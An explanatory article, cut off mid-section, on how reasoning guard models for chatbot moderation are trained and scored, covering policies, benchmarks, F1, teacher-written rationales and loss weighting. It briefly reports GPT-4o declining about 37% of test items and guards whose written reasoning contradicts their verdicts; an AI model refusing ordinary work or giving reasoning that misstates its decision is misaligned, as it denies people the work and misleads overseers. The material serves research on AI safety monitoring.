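# How reasoning-based guard models are trained

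## What a reasoning guard model does and how it is scored

A guard model is a language model that labels a user's message to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer, as allowed or not allowed. The software around it can then block the text, ask the chatbot for a new answer or pass the case to a person. A reasoning guard model writes out an argument, called the rationale, before it gives the label, called the verdict. Some of these guards also take a developer's written policy as input and apply it to the text.

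A reasoning guard takes a policy *p* and a text *x*, and writes a rationale *r* and a verdict *y*. It defines a probability P(r, y | p, x), the chance that it writes a given rationale and verdict when it receives a given policy and text. A guard that skips the rationale defines P(y | p, x), and a harm classifier that receives no policy defines P(y | x). One danger is that a guard can receive *p* and still give verdicts that hardly depend on it. It is much less clear which parts of the usual training recipe prevent this than how to train a good detector of familiar harms.

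Whether a message is safe can depend on the policy *p*. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game developer whose policy permits graphic fights, including blood and dead bodies, but no severed limbs. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a scene in which a knight kills a bandit and leaves him in a pool of blood. Under the game developer's policy, the rationale should note the killing, the blood and the corpse, state that all three are permitted, and end with the verdict "safe". A homework service for children might forbid graphic violence, which would make the same message unsafe. If the knight also cuts off the bandit's arm, the game developer's policy forbids the scene too.

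The verdict can be a single label or a list of broken rules. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats a policy as an ordered list of rules, each with an identifier that has meaning only within that policy, and its guard must name every rule the text violates. Small differences in wording matter, because an AI agent that tries and fails to delete a file has broken a rule against attempting deletions but not one against completing them.

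### From fixed categories to a developer's own rules

Earlier guard models mostly applied their developers' rules. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) and the Allen Institute's WildGuard (2024) are language models fine-tuned on labelled conversations to give a verdict without a rationale. Their training used a fixed taxonomy of harms, such as violence, sexual content and self-harm. WildGuard's data covers 13 subcategories.

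A traditional safety classifier, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, learns from thousands of labelled examples and never sees the policy behind them. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, and developers have to retrain it when the rules change. Llama Guard's prompt does contain definitions of the categories, which a developer can replace. However, *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (2026), by Liu, Baldini and colleagues, found that Llama Guard and Google's similar ShieldGemma still overfit the policies in their training data, so replacing the definitions helps less than a developer might hope.

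OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. It is a fine-tuned version of the company's open-weight gpt-oss models and comes in sizes of 120 and 20 billion parameters. A developer puts the policy in the system message and the text in the user message, and sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), though the model can handle about 10,000. The guide also warns that each additional policy in the prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

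OpenAI discloses little about training. Its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that the company trained the models to reason from a provided policy, added no biological or cybersecurity data, and did not directly optimize the reasoning text. The announcement adds that training for an internal predecessor, Safety Reasoner, began with reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, with a reward for matching human experts' judgments. Neither document gives the number of training examples, the range of policies they covered or the exact reward. OpenAI calls the released models an implementation of the internal approach, but that description does not establish whether they went through the same training steps.

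NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, which came out a month later, is a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned from Google's Gemma-3-4B-it. Developers can switch the rationale on or off. NVIDIA discloses more about the training data. It used Qwen3-32B, a larger model by Alibaba, to write rationales for the existing labels in two datasets, one on content safety and one on keeping a chatbot to its assigned topic. It then trained the guard on one-sentence versions of these rationales to reduce delay. The model card's entry on the size of the training data names the datasets but gives no counts. NVIDIA also warns in the card that performance may be worse on very specific custom policies, an important limitation because support for custom policies is the model's selling point.

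### The training recipe in outline

Four techniques recur in this field.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** takes a model that already handles language and adjusts its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to example answers, token by token.
- **Distillation** is training on answers that a stronger model, the teacher, has written. For guards, the teacher usually receives the text along with the correct label and writes the reasoning that leads to it.
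- **Preference optimization** uses pairs of answers to the same input, one better and one worse. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.
- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model produce its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a guard the score can be as simple as whether the verdict matches the stored label.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, a study from NVIDIA, combine most of these. They used a different base model and teacher from those of the Nemotron guard, so the study documents the method more than the product. In order, the stages are:

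1. Take a dataset of conversations that already has harm labels but no reasoning.
2. Have a teacher write a rationale for each item.
3. Filter out rationales that ramble, repeat themselves or mention that the label was given in advance.
4. Fine-tune a small model to produce the rationale and then the verdict.
5. Find hard samples, the items near the decision boundary on which models disagree.
6. Train again on those, by more fine-tuning, preference optimization or reinforcement learning.
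7. Add conversations with their own rules about permitted topics, so that the guard adapts better to custom policies.

Other teams drop or reorder stages. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) goes from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) follows supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and varies the policy from the start. A developer could run the first six stages with a single fixed taxonomy. Only the seventh directly trains the guard to use the policy's content.

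### Precision, recall and F1

Most results for guards come as F1 scores, which combine two simpler numbers. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations. Recall is the share of violations that the guard flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 out of 100 texts break the policy. The guard flags 25 texts, and 15 of those are real violations. Precision is 60% (15/25), recall is 75% (15/20), and F1 is about 67%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 85% because it also counts the 70 harmless texts the guard passed correctly, which F1 ignores.

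F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. When Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard with a fixed taxonomy, on 543 conversations with custom policies, it caught 6 of the 267 violations and raised no false alarms. This gave it a precision of 100% but an F1 of 4.4%. Its accuracy was 52% because about half of the conversations were compliant.

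F1 can also make a guard look better than it is. On a test where half of the items are violations, a guard that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. In the same study, a system called Laya-Typed-Decisions, running with truncated inputs, flagged about 913 of the 1,000 items in a balanced test. Its F1 was 66% and its accuracy was 52%. An F1 in the sixties on a balanced test therefore means little unless one also checks the accuracy or the false alarms.

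### Harm-detection tests

The older tests measure whether a guard recognises harmful content. The table lists five common test sets, with the sizes Liu and colleagues used.

| Test set | Items | What the guard judges |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | Real user messages to a chatbot, including jailbreak attempts |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | Texts that OpenAI released with a 2022 paper on moderation |
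| WildGuardTest | 1,756 prompts, 1,768 responses | Synthetic conversations, some of them adversarial |
| XSTest | 446 | Responses to requests that probe for exaggerated caution |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | Responses across 14 categories of harm |

Each set has one standard of harm behind its labels, and that standard does not change from item to item.

### Policy-following tests

Newer benchmarks supply rules along with the text. DynaBench, by Hoover and colleagues, is the set of 543 conversations on which Qwen3Guard did so badly. Its policies have a median of ten rules and a maximum of 91, and none of the rules appears in the accompanying training data. Some items, labelled "Ultra Safety", have policies that forbid language the usual harm lists accept. Others, labelled "Anti Safety", have policies that permit something guards often flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

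Many of DynaBench's other rules have nothing to do with harm. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) object in *SafePyramid* that rules such as "Never use emojis" make it closer to a test of instruction following than of safety policy. That is fair as to subject matter, but an emoji rule is a rather good test of whether a guard's verdict depends on the policy, since no amount of training on harmful content would teach a guard to flag an emoji.

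CoSApien comes from the same work as the game developer's policy. It has five human-written policies with 40 prompts each, some wholly allowed, some wholly forbidden and some mixed. Its makers designed it to test whether a chat model's replies are helpful and stay within the policy, and Sreedhar and colleagues reused it to test guards. Because CoSApien has only 200 prompts, small differences between guards' scores deserve little weight.

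GuardSet-X, now called Poly-Guard, is the largest of these datasets. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and education, and generated more than 100,000 items. For each rule, a model wrote a text that violates it and then a harmless text on the same topic. Because both texts are paired with the same rule, a guard with a good general sense of harm could score well without consulting the rule. *LPG* (2026) reports a stricter use of the dataset that changes the order of the rules.

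AdaptiveSafety, the balanced set by Feng and colleagues, contains records of AI agents at work, with their tool calls and the results, under policies of 1 to 100 rules. It includes policy counterfactuals, in which the record stays the same but a permission, threshold or exception in the policy changes. Of the four sets, it most directly tests whether a guard follows its policy.

SafePyramid is harder than any of them. A guard must identify every broken rule and no others, typically five to seven out of 16 to 33. At the first level the rules are independent, at the second they have exceptions and conditions, and at the third an invented vocabulary replaces familiar concepts. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got the set exactly right in 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2% of cases at the three levels. When the researchers gave it one rule at a time, with the relevant context already sorted, it scored 46.5%,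 42.3% and 8.0%. Much of the drop at the second level therefore comes from working out how a long list of rules fits together. The invented vocabulary is a separate obstacle that remained even with this help.

The results table of Sreedhar and colleagues has a column headed "Dynaguard", which refers to DynaGuardrail, a dataset by Neill and colleagues. The dataset covers four areas: general AI safety, a ban on financial advice, a ban on tax advice, and protection against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a text. It is unrelated to DynaBench or to the DynaGuard models that Hoover and colleagues trained. Confusing the two tests can mislead a reader who compares papers, because WildGuard has an F1 of about 60% on DynaGuardrail and 21% on DynaBench.

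### Why good harm detection is not policy following

A test can check whether a guard model follows its policy by pairing each text with two policies that call for opposite verdicts. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it gets one item in each pair right and scores 50%, however well it detects harm. The same guard could score 100% on a harm-detection set, where one standard applies to every item, so a high score there doesn't show whether a guard follows its policy.

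Measured scores come apart in just this way. Hoover and colleagues compared guards on six harm-detection sets and on DynaBench:

| Guard | Average F1 on harm detection | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |

The three guards have similar harm-detection averages in the first column. In the second, the guard trained on thousands of different policies scores clearly higher than the other two. GuardReasoner and WildGuard were not built to take a developer's policy, so part of their low score may reflect an unfamiliar input. Even so, the harm-detection average is not good evidence of how well a guard applies such a policy, because it doesn't reveal this weakness.

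OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern for a guard built to take policies. Its internal test counts an answer as right only if the verdict is correct under every one of several policies. Fine-tuning raised the larger model's accuracy on this test from 32.5% to 46.3%, and its F1 on ToxicChat from 76.7% to 79.3%. The two measures are on different scales and outsiders cannot rerun the internal test, so the exact ratio between the gains means little, but anyone who looked only at ToxicChat would have missed most of the change. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) similarly reports that several guards that screen images often detect risky content but do not consistently revise their verdicts when the policy changes.

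Scores on policy-following sets need some caution too. In tests by Feng and colleagues, DynaGuard-8B was 80% accurate on DynaBench, which its makers built, and 64% accurate on AdaptiveSafety. AdaGuard-8B, trained on the AdaptiveSafety data, was 90% accurate on that set and 77% on DynaBench. Each guard did best on the kind of policy and text it was trained on, even though the test items were new to it.

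## Getting rationales from a stronger model

Developers have a teacher model write the rationales because paying people to write them for 100,000 labelled texts would be expensive. The teacher usually sees the correct verdict, *y\**, so its rationales reach that verdict. However, the teacher is explaining a verdict it was given, whereas the guard will have to work out the verdict itself.

### GuardReasonerTrain

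Liu and colleagues built a dataset called GuardReasonerTrain for their guard, GuardReasoner. They took four public moderation datasets and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the user's prompt, the chatbot's response and the correct labels for each example. The labels cover up to three questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. GPT-4o then wrote the reasoning under four instructions: think step by step, make each step as small as possible, keep the conclusion consistent with the reasoning, and follow a set format.

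| Seed dataset | Labelled examples | Examples with rationales | Steps per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTrain | 86,759 | 86,759 | 3.73 |
| AegisTrain | 10,798 | 10,798 | 3.43 |
| BeaverTailsTrain | 27,186 | 27,186 | 3.33 |
| ToxicChatTrain | 5,082 | 2,801 | 3.25 |
| Total | 129,825 | 127,544 | 3.61 |

The resulting dataset has 460,659 reasoning steps. ToxicChat lost 45% of its examples, and the paper doesn't explain why. The other three source datasets kept every example, which would be unlikely with a serious quality filter, and the paper doesn't describe one.

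GPT-4o received no policy, so it had to justify each label using its own sense of what is harmful. WildGuard supplied 68% of the labels. Liu and colleagues consider the lack of fixed categories a strength because the guard can name kinds of harm that aren't on any list. For a developer with custom rules, it seems more like a gap, since a guard that imitates these rationales gets no practice reading and applying a rule.

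The 8-billion-parameter guard outperformed its teacher, GPT-4o, with an average F1 of 84.1 across the three tasks against 78.6 for GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt. This is less surprising given that GPT-4o had the correct labels when it wrote the rationales but not when it was tested. The gap may also overstate the guard's advantage, because GPT-4o declined to process about 37% of the test items and the researchers counted those as "harmful" or "refused" verdicts.

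### NVIDIA's filters

Sreedhar and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. For each example from WildGuardMix or Aegis 2.0, they gave R1 the conversation, the correct labels and that dataset's taxonomy of harm categories. The printed taxonomies contain only category names, such as "Fraud/Deception" or "Immoral/Unethical", so R1 had to infer what each category covers.

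The prompt tells R1 to use the taxonomy to determine *why* the texts fall into the harmful categories. The template has the same wording for texts labeled "unharmful", where it makes little sense. When the trained guard is in use, its prompt tells it to determine *if* the texts fall into any of the categories, which is harder.

R1 was also instructed not to mention the labels but often did. The researchers read 100 rationales and found three common faults: explicit references to the correct labels, repetitive phrasing, and far too much deliberation. They wrote text-matching patterns to catch leaked labels and overthinking, checked for repeated word sequences, and had a language model judge the rest. They then had R1 rewrite rationales and repeated the cycle of reading and filtering. The study does not report how many rationales failed, so it is hard to tell how much difference the filters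 made.

### Why removing the leak is not enough

An example in the appendix of *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows a safety label leaking into the rationale. A user asks how to ride the subway without paying, and a chatbot describes two ways. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 then generates an explanation of why the exchange is unsafe, which mentions that "the safety assessment says it's unsafe" under a category covering violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. The model quickly identifies fare evasion as theft, but has trouble justifying the category it was given and suggests that a fare dodger might resist when caught.

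An invented case shows why deleting the mention of the label doesn't fix such a rationale. Suppose a hunting outfitter runs a chatbot whose policy permits questions about rifles, ammunition and killing game, but forbids help with hunting out of season. A user writes: "Deer season closed on Sunday. Which cartridge should I use for a buck at 200 yards this weekend?" The correct verdict is "unsafe". A teacher could produce any of these:

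- **Leaked:** "The label is unsafe, so the message must break the policy. It concerns guns and killing an animal. Unsafe."
- **Leak removed:** "The message asks for help with a firearm in order to kill an animal. Weapons are dangerous. Unsafe."
- **Sound:** "The policy permits questions about cartridges and killing deer. However, the user says the season has closed and plans to shoot this weekend. The policy forbids help with hunting out of season. Unsafe."

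Searching for the word "label" filters out only the leaked version. The version with the leak removed reaches the right verdict, and its conclusion more or less follows, but the policy explicitly rules out the reason it gives. If the user had asked the same question during the season, that reasoning would still give "unsafe", incorrectly. A guard trained on thousands of rationales like this could learn to react to mentions of guns while appearing to apply the policy's rules.

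### Hiding the verdict from the teacher

The alternative is to let the teacher reason without the label and keep the rationale only if its verdict is correct. Both methods go back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model generated its own training rationales for arithmetic, maths problems and common-sense questions. The model attempted each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the correct answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. Progress eventually stalled because questions the model always got wrong never entered the training data. The researchers then showed the model the correct answers to the questions it had failed, collected its rationales, and deleted the hints before training, as if the model had worked the answers out alone.

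The two kinds of teacher sample from different distributions:

- with the label: *r* ~ P(*r* | *p*, *x*, *y\**)
- without the label: (*r*, *y*) ~ P(*r*, *y* | *p*, *x*), kept only if *y* = *y\**

In the second method, the teacher works from the same inputs as the trained guard, which are the text *x* and the policy *p*, if there is one. However, the filter discards the items the teacher gets wrong, which include the hardest ones.

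Filtering by verdict is also weaker for moderation than for maths. Zelikman and colleagues warn that binary decisions yield many poor rationales, because a model can guess the right answer half the time. Suppose a teacher reasons soundly on a share *q* of items and otherwise guesses between "safe" and "unsafe". The filter keeps *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 of the items, and 2*q*/(1 + *q*) of those have sound reasoning. On difficult items with *q* = 0.2, the filter keeps 60% of the rationales, of which only a third are sound. With five possible answers, it would keep 36%, of which more than half would be sound. A verdict that lists every broken rule is harder to guess, so the filter should work better for guards that have to name the rules.

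Custom policies probably make the loss of hard examples worse. The teacher will often mislabel items where a policy departs from the teacher's usual sense of harm, such as when a hunting outfitter's policy permits questions about killing deer. If the filter removes the items the teacher gets wrong, the policy and ordinary caution will agree on most of the remaining text, and a guard can learn to label that text correctly without reading the policy. Showing the teacher the correct label keeps the hard examples in the training data, but their rationales then need closer checking.

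Some projects combine the two. *SkillFactory* (2025), which is about general reasoning, gives a model the correct answer to questions that are too difficult for it, forbids it to mention the hint, and drops outputs that contain the word "hint". For guards, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies full distillation only where the teacher agrees with the correct label. It also trains the guard directly on the correct labels, so examples where the teacher disagrees can still be used. *LPG* is a related method that also has a teacher write structured rationales.

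Telling a teacher to keep quiet about the answer may backfire. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a known answer steers the reasoning. One of their measures compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view. For a question *Q*, an answer *A* and a rationale *R* of |*R*| tokens, it is:

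A_traj = (1/|*R*|) Σₜ [H(next token | *Q*, *R* so far) − H(next token | *Q*, *A*, *R* so far)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and a high score means that the answer largely determines what the model writes. In tests on general chatbot questions, telling the model to conceal the answer reduced the overlap in wording between rationale and answer but raised this score. Having the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "plan" or "infer", reduced both the overlap and the score. When a fine-tuned teacher wrote the outlines and rationales, students trained on them scored up to 10 points higher than students trained on the concealed-answer rationales.

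This is some reason to doubt that NVIDIA's instruction and its search for leaked labels solved the problem. The evidence is indirect, though, because the answers in this experiment were full chatbot responses, which contain much more for a rationale to copy than a one-word moderation label.

### Checking rationales against the policy

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, come closest to a filter that would catch the hunting rationale with its leak removed. They took prompts and responses from GuardReasonerTrain and had DeepSeek-R1 write new rationales under a written "safety constitution" with eight dimensions of risk and 25 categories. Each finished example, which they call a policy-to-decision trajectory, contains the constitution, the text, the rationale and the verdict. A language model then scores the rationale in two ways:

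- **Policy grounding (S_pg)** measures whether the rationale picks out the relevant rule and applies it correctly to the text.
- **Decision entailment (S_de)** measures whether the verdict follows from the rationale.

The researchers combine the scores as S = λS_pg + (1 − λ)S_de, where λ sets the weight of each, and keep the example if S reaches a threshold. A higher threshold gives cleaner rationales but fewer of them. The printed rubric for entailment runs from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 3 mean that the rationale and verdict flatly contradict each other, and overgeneralising, such as calling a text harmful because of one neutral word, loses three points. Because S is a weighted sum, a rationale that clearly supports its verdict can still pass with rather weak grounding.

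Wang and colleagues removed each score from the filter in turn and retrained their 7-billion-parameter guard:

| Filter | Average F1 on prompts | Average F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| Without policy grounding | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Without decision entailment | 80.9 | 81.0 |

Policy grounding contributed more than decision entailment in both columns. This fits the hunting example, where the entailment check would let the bad rationale through. The experiment supports checking a rationale against the rules, but it doesn't show that the guard would follow different rules, because all ten test sets measure harm detection and the constitution never changed.

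ConsisGuard also has a second training stage for guards that identify a risk in the rationale but still answer "safe". The researchers find the attention heads (parts of the network that carry information between tokens) that matter most for the rationale and for the verdict. They penalise the guard when the activity of those heads differs from a reference recorded on consistent examples. This stage added about 0.5 points on prompts and 0.9 on responses, which is less than the policy-grounding filter added.

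Two details make the results harder to interpret. The paper states that R1 received the correct verdict, but its printed teacher prompt has no place for one and asks R1 to determine whether the request is harmful. The researchers use the judge's scores both to select training data and to show that the guard became more consistent, and they acknowledge that the scores may inherit the judge's biases. The F1 results are better evidence because they don't depend on the judge in this way.

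### Writing the explanation after the verdict

ThinkGuard avoids the mismatch between teacher and guard by changing the order. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the safety guidelines and the correct labels from BeaverTails, and had them write a critique of each conversation. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to give its verdict first and the critique second. The training loss adds the two parts together:

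L = −log P(*y* | *x*) − Σₜ log P(*c*ₜ | *c* so far, *x*, *y*)

The critique *c* depends on the verdict *y* in the formula, just as it did for the teacher, so the guard learns to explain a verdict it has already given. A developer can stop the guard after the verdict to save time, but the critique comes too late to change the verdict.

Even so, training on critiques seems to have helped. The model trained this way averaged 74.8 F1 over four harm-detection sets, against 72.3 for the same model trained only on labels. The gains came from ToxicChat (63.5 against 56.0) and WildGuardMix (78.7 against 73.8). On BeaverTails itself, label-only training did slightly better (83.7 against 82.3).

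Wen and colleagues also trained a version that explains before giving its verdict. With 15,000 examples, its accuracy on BeaverTails was 78.1%, against 81.2% for the version that gives the verdict first. With 9,000 examples, the verdict-first version again had higher accuracy but lower F1 (69.9 against 71.0), so the paper's claim of a consistent advantage is a bit too strong. Explaining first may lower accuracy because critiques written by a teacher that knows the label are poor examples of reasoning that has to come before the verdict. The experiment can't confirm this, because it included no critiques written without seeing the label.

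### What is known about rationale quality and the choice of teacher

There is little direct evidence on the quality of these rationales. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that they did not thoroughly analyze whether their rationales are correct and that they relied on a single teacher. They read 100 examples to find faults for the filters to catch, but this produced no error rate.

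Liu and colleagues had people check the trained guard's explanations, but not GPT-4o's. In cases where the guard disagreed with the test label, three annotators read its prediction and explanation, then chose a label again. They agreed with one another 93.8% of the time, and the corrected labels raised the guard's average F1 from 84.1 to 91.0. The procedure favoured the guard, because the annotators relabelled only its apparent errors and saw its argument when they did. The researchers call the procedure a crude proxy for explainability.

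The corrections suggest that moderation labels contain many mistakes. If the training labels have similar problems, a teacher that receives them will write a fluent argument for each wrong one. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) argues that reasoning trained to support the stored label does not protect against errors in that label. A teacher that works without the labels would at least disagree with some of the wrong ones, but filtering out those disagreements would remove difficult items along with mislabelled ones.

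Wen and colleagues used two teachers but did not report separate results for each. The available comparisons of teachers come from training chat models to handle dangerous requests, and their results are mixed. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares three sources of training data for a 7-billion-parameter model. Data from two much larger teachers, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, reduced successful attacks far more than data the model wrote for itself. *ThinkSafe* (2026) finds that larger teachers do not always improve the balance between safety and general reasoning ability, and that a teacher from another model family can harm the student's reasoning even when the two are similar in size.

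A guard only has to classify text, so damage to its general reasoning may matter less, which would favour the larger teacher. This is a guess, and testing it would require training the same guard on the same labelled examples with rationales from different teachers, then evaluating it on policies where the teachers' default judgments would be wrong.

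## Supervised fine-tuning on rationales and verdicts

Once they have the rationales, developers fine-tune a smaller model to write each rationale followed by its verdict. Liu and colleagues call this step reasoning supervised fine-tuning, or R-SFT.

### The R-SFT loss

The loss for GuardReasoner is:

L = −E [log P_θ(*R*, *Y* | *I*, *X*, *S*)], averaged over examples (*X*, *S*, *R*, *Y*) from *D*

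- *X* is the user's prompt and *S* is the chatbot's response.
- *R* is the teacher's rationale and *Y* is the correct verdict.
- *I* is the instruction that tells the guard what to do.
- *D* is the training set, GuardReasonerTrain, and E is the average over it.
- θ stands for the guard's weights, and P_θ is the probability that a guard with those weights writes *R* and then *Y*.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability splits into two sums:

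log P_θ(*R*, *Y* | *I*, *X*, *S*) = Σₜ log P_θ(*R*ₜ | *I*, *X*, *S*, *R* so far) + Σₜ log P_θ(*Y*ₜ | *I*, *X*, *S*, *R*, *Y* so far)

If the guard gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss per token.

In the second sum, the guard predicts the verdict given the teacher's rationale, which usually states the conclusion, so the verdict is easy to predict. The harder prediction comes earlier, where the rationale first indicates "harmful" or "unharmful". In use, the guard has to rely on its own rationale, and R-SFT doesn't train it to recover when that rationale is wrong.

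Because GuardReasoner's instruction *I* never changes during training, the guard can reach the lowest possible loss even if its verdicts don't depend on *I*. If the examples included different policies that required different verdicts, the same loss would penalise a guard that ignored the policies.

Liu and colleagues trained three guards, starting from Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used these settings for all three:

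| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights updated | All |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 3 |
| Initial learning rate | 5e-5, with a cosine schedule |
| Batch size | 384 examples |
| Maximum length | 2,048 tokens |
| Optimizer | AdamW |

With 127,544 examples, this comes to about 1,000 weight updates. R-SFT of the 8B model took 25 GPU-hours, compared with 21 for label-only training on the same number of examples. The relative increase was larger in use, where rationales raised the time per query from about 14 to 36 milliseconds.

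### How much the verdict counts

The finished 8B guard generates about 260 tokens per query, while its label-only counterpart generates about 17, including fixed wording around the three labels. If the guard's verdict is about as long, it makes up roughly 7% of the output. An unweighted loss counts every token equally, so about 93% of its terms would come from the rationale.

Weighting tokens equally gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the full text, as *VCORE* (2025) explains, so it is a natural default for a model that should imitate that text. But a developer who deploys a guard cares more about the verdict than about the wording of the rationale.

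The verdict's share of the training signal may also differ from its 7% share of the tokens. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds that a minority of high-loss tokens provides most of the training signal in long reasoning texts. The verdict may therefore contribute more than 7% while the guard still predicts it poorly, and less once the guard has learned to copy the rationale's conclusion.

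Feng and colleagues increase the verdict's share directly when they fine-tune AdaGuard. Their loss gives each token *t* a weight λₜ:

L = −Σₜ λₜ log P_θ(token *t* | input, output so far) / Σₜ λₜ

The weight is 4 for tokens in the label, 1 for the rest of the answer, and 0 for the input. At GuardReasoner's lengths, with 17 verdict tokens and 243 others, the verdict's share would become:

4 × 17 / (4 × 17 + 243) ≈ 22%

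AdaGuard's own answers have different lengths, so its actual share will differ. Feng and colleagues did not train a version without the extra weight, so their results can't show whether it helped.

The better evidence comes from Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. Their guard, ARBITER, writes a short case for calling a prompt safe, another for calling it unsafe, and a comparison of the two. It then names the winning side and gives a label, with the offending phrases if the prompt is unsafe. The loss averages over the tokens of each part separately before adding the parts together:

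L = Σ_c λ_c L_c, where L_c is the average loss over the tokens in part *c*

The label's contribution then no longer depends on how long the reasoning is. Islam and colleagues gave the label and the offending phrases a weight of 1, the named winner 0.5, and the reasoning and formatting 0.1 each. They also added a term that pulls the model's internal representation of the comparison towards that of the correct side. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) proposes a similar separation for models that answer questions about images, because long reasoning can outweigh a short wrong answer in the loss.

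Islam and colleagues compared the two losses on guards that write a single ordinary rationale as well as on the two-sided version. These are the F1 scores for the ordinary rationale:

| Training data | Loss | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Standard | 83.6 | 79.8 | 58.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Separate averages | 86.8 | 83.3 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | Standard | 81.0 | 87.4 | 67.4 |
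| WildGuardMix | Separate averages | 81.8 | 89.2 | 65.9 |
| ToxicChat | Standard | 47.0 | 70.1 | 52.6 |
| ToxicChat | Separate averages | 75.8 | 73.5 | 83.3 |

Separate averages did better in eight of the nine comparisons. The gains of around 30 points after training on ToxicChat are probably not typical, because a guard's score of 52.6 on the kind of data it was trained on suggests a failed run. After training on WildGuardMix, the changes were between −1.5 and +1.9 points.

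The exact weights seem to matter less than the separate averaging. When the researchers started with every weight at 1 and changed one at a time, F1 on held-out Aegis data stayed between 87.0 and 88.7. Cutting the label's weight to 0.05 made almost no difference (88.2 against 88.1). That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the guard names the winning side just before the label, that step kept its full weight, and the two agree 99.5% of the time.

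A low weight on the reasoning may make it less consistent with the verdict. Two annotators read 200 of ARBITER's outputs and found that the written comparison matched the final label in only about 85% of them. In the rest, the comparison would mislead a developer about the verdict. The weight of 0.1 and the 40-token limit on the comparison could both contribute, but the researchers did not repeat the check with other settings. Such mismatches would be more serious in a guard with custom policies, which should apply the rules in its rationale. All three test sets measure harm detection, so the effect of loss weighting on policy following is unknown.

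### What R-SFT added to GuardReasoner

Liu and colleagues compared R-SFT with two label-only baselines. One used only WildGuard's training data, and the other used all four source datasets. The scores are average F1 over detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals:

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard | 74.32 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
| Labels only, four datasets | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
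| R-SFT, four datasets | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |

R-SFT outperformed label-only training at every model size, and the preference training that followed added less than one point. The size of R-SFT's gain depends on the baseline, especially at 8B, where it is 15.9 points over label-only training on four datasets but 4.5 points over label-only training on WildGuard alone.

The four-dataset baseline is the natural comparison because it uses the same sources as R-SFT, but the larger 8B model's score is suspiciously low. Adding three datasets to WildGuard reduced F1 by 11 points, although the paper describes the two baselines as comparable. Most of the loss came from refusal detection, where F1 fell from 87.7 to 56.6. F1 on harmful prompts fell from 74.3 to 66.1, while F1 on harmful responses rose from 74.7 to 79.8. Such a sharp drop in refusal detection, despite the gain on harmful responses,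 suggests a problem with the labels, the output format or the training run. Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop.

The smaller baselines don't collapse in this way, but they may still be weak. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reports an average F1 of 81.42 for a label-only 1B guard trained on the same corpus, slightly above GuardReasoner's 81.01 after R-SFT. The ablation is good evidence that R-SFT produces a competent harm detector, but poor evidence of how much the rationales contribute.

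### NVIDIA's controlled study

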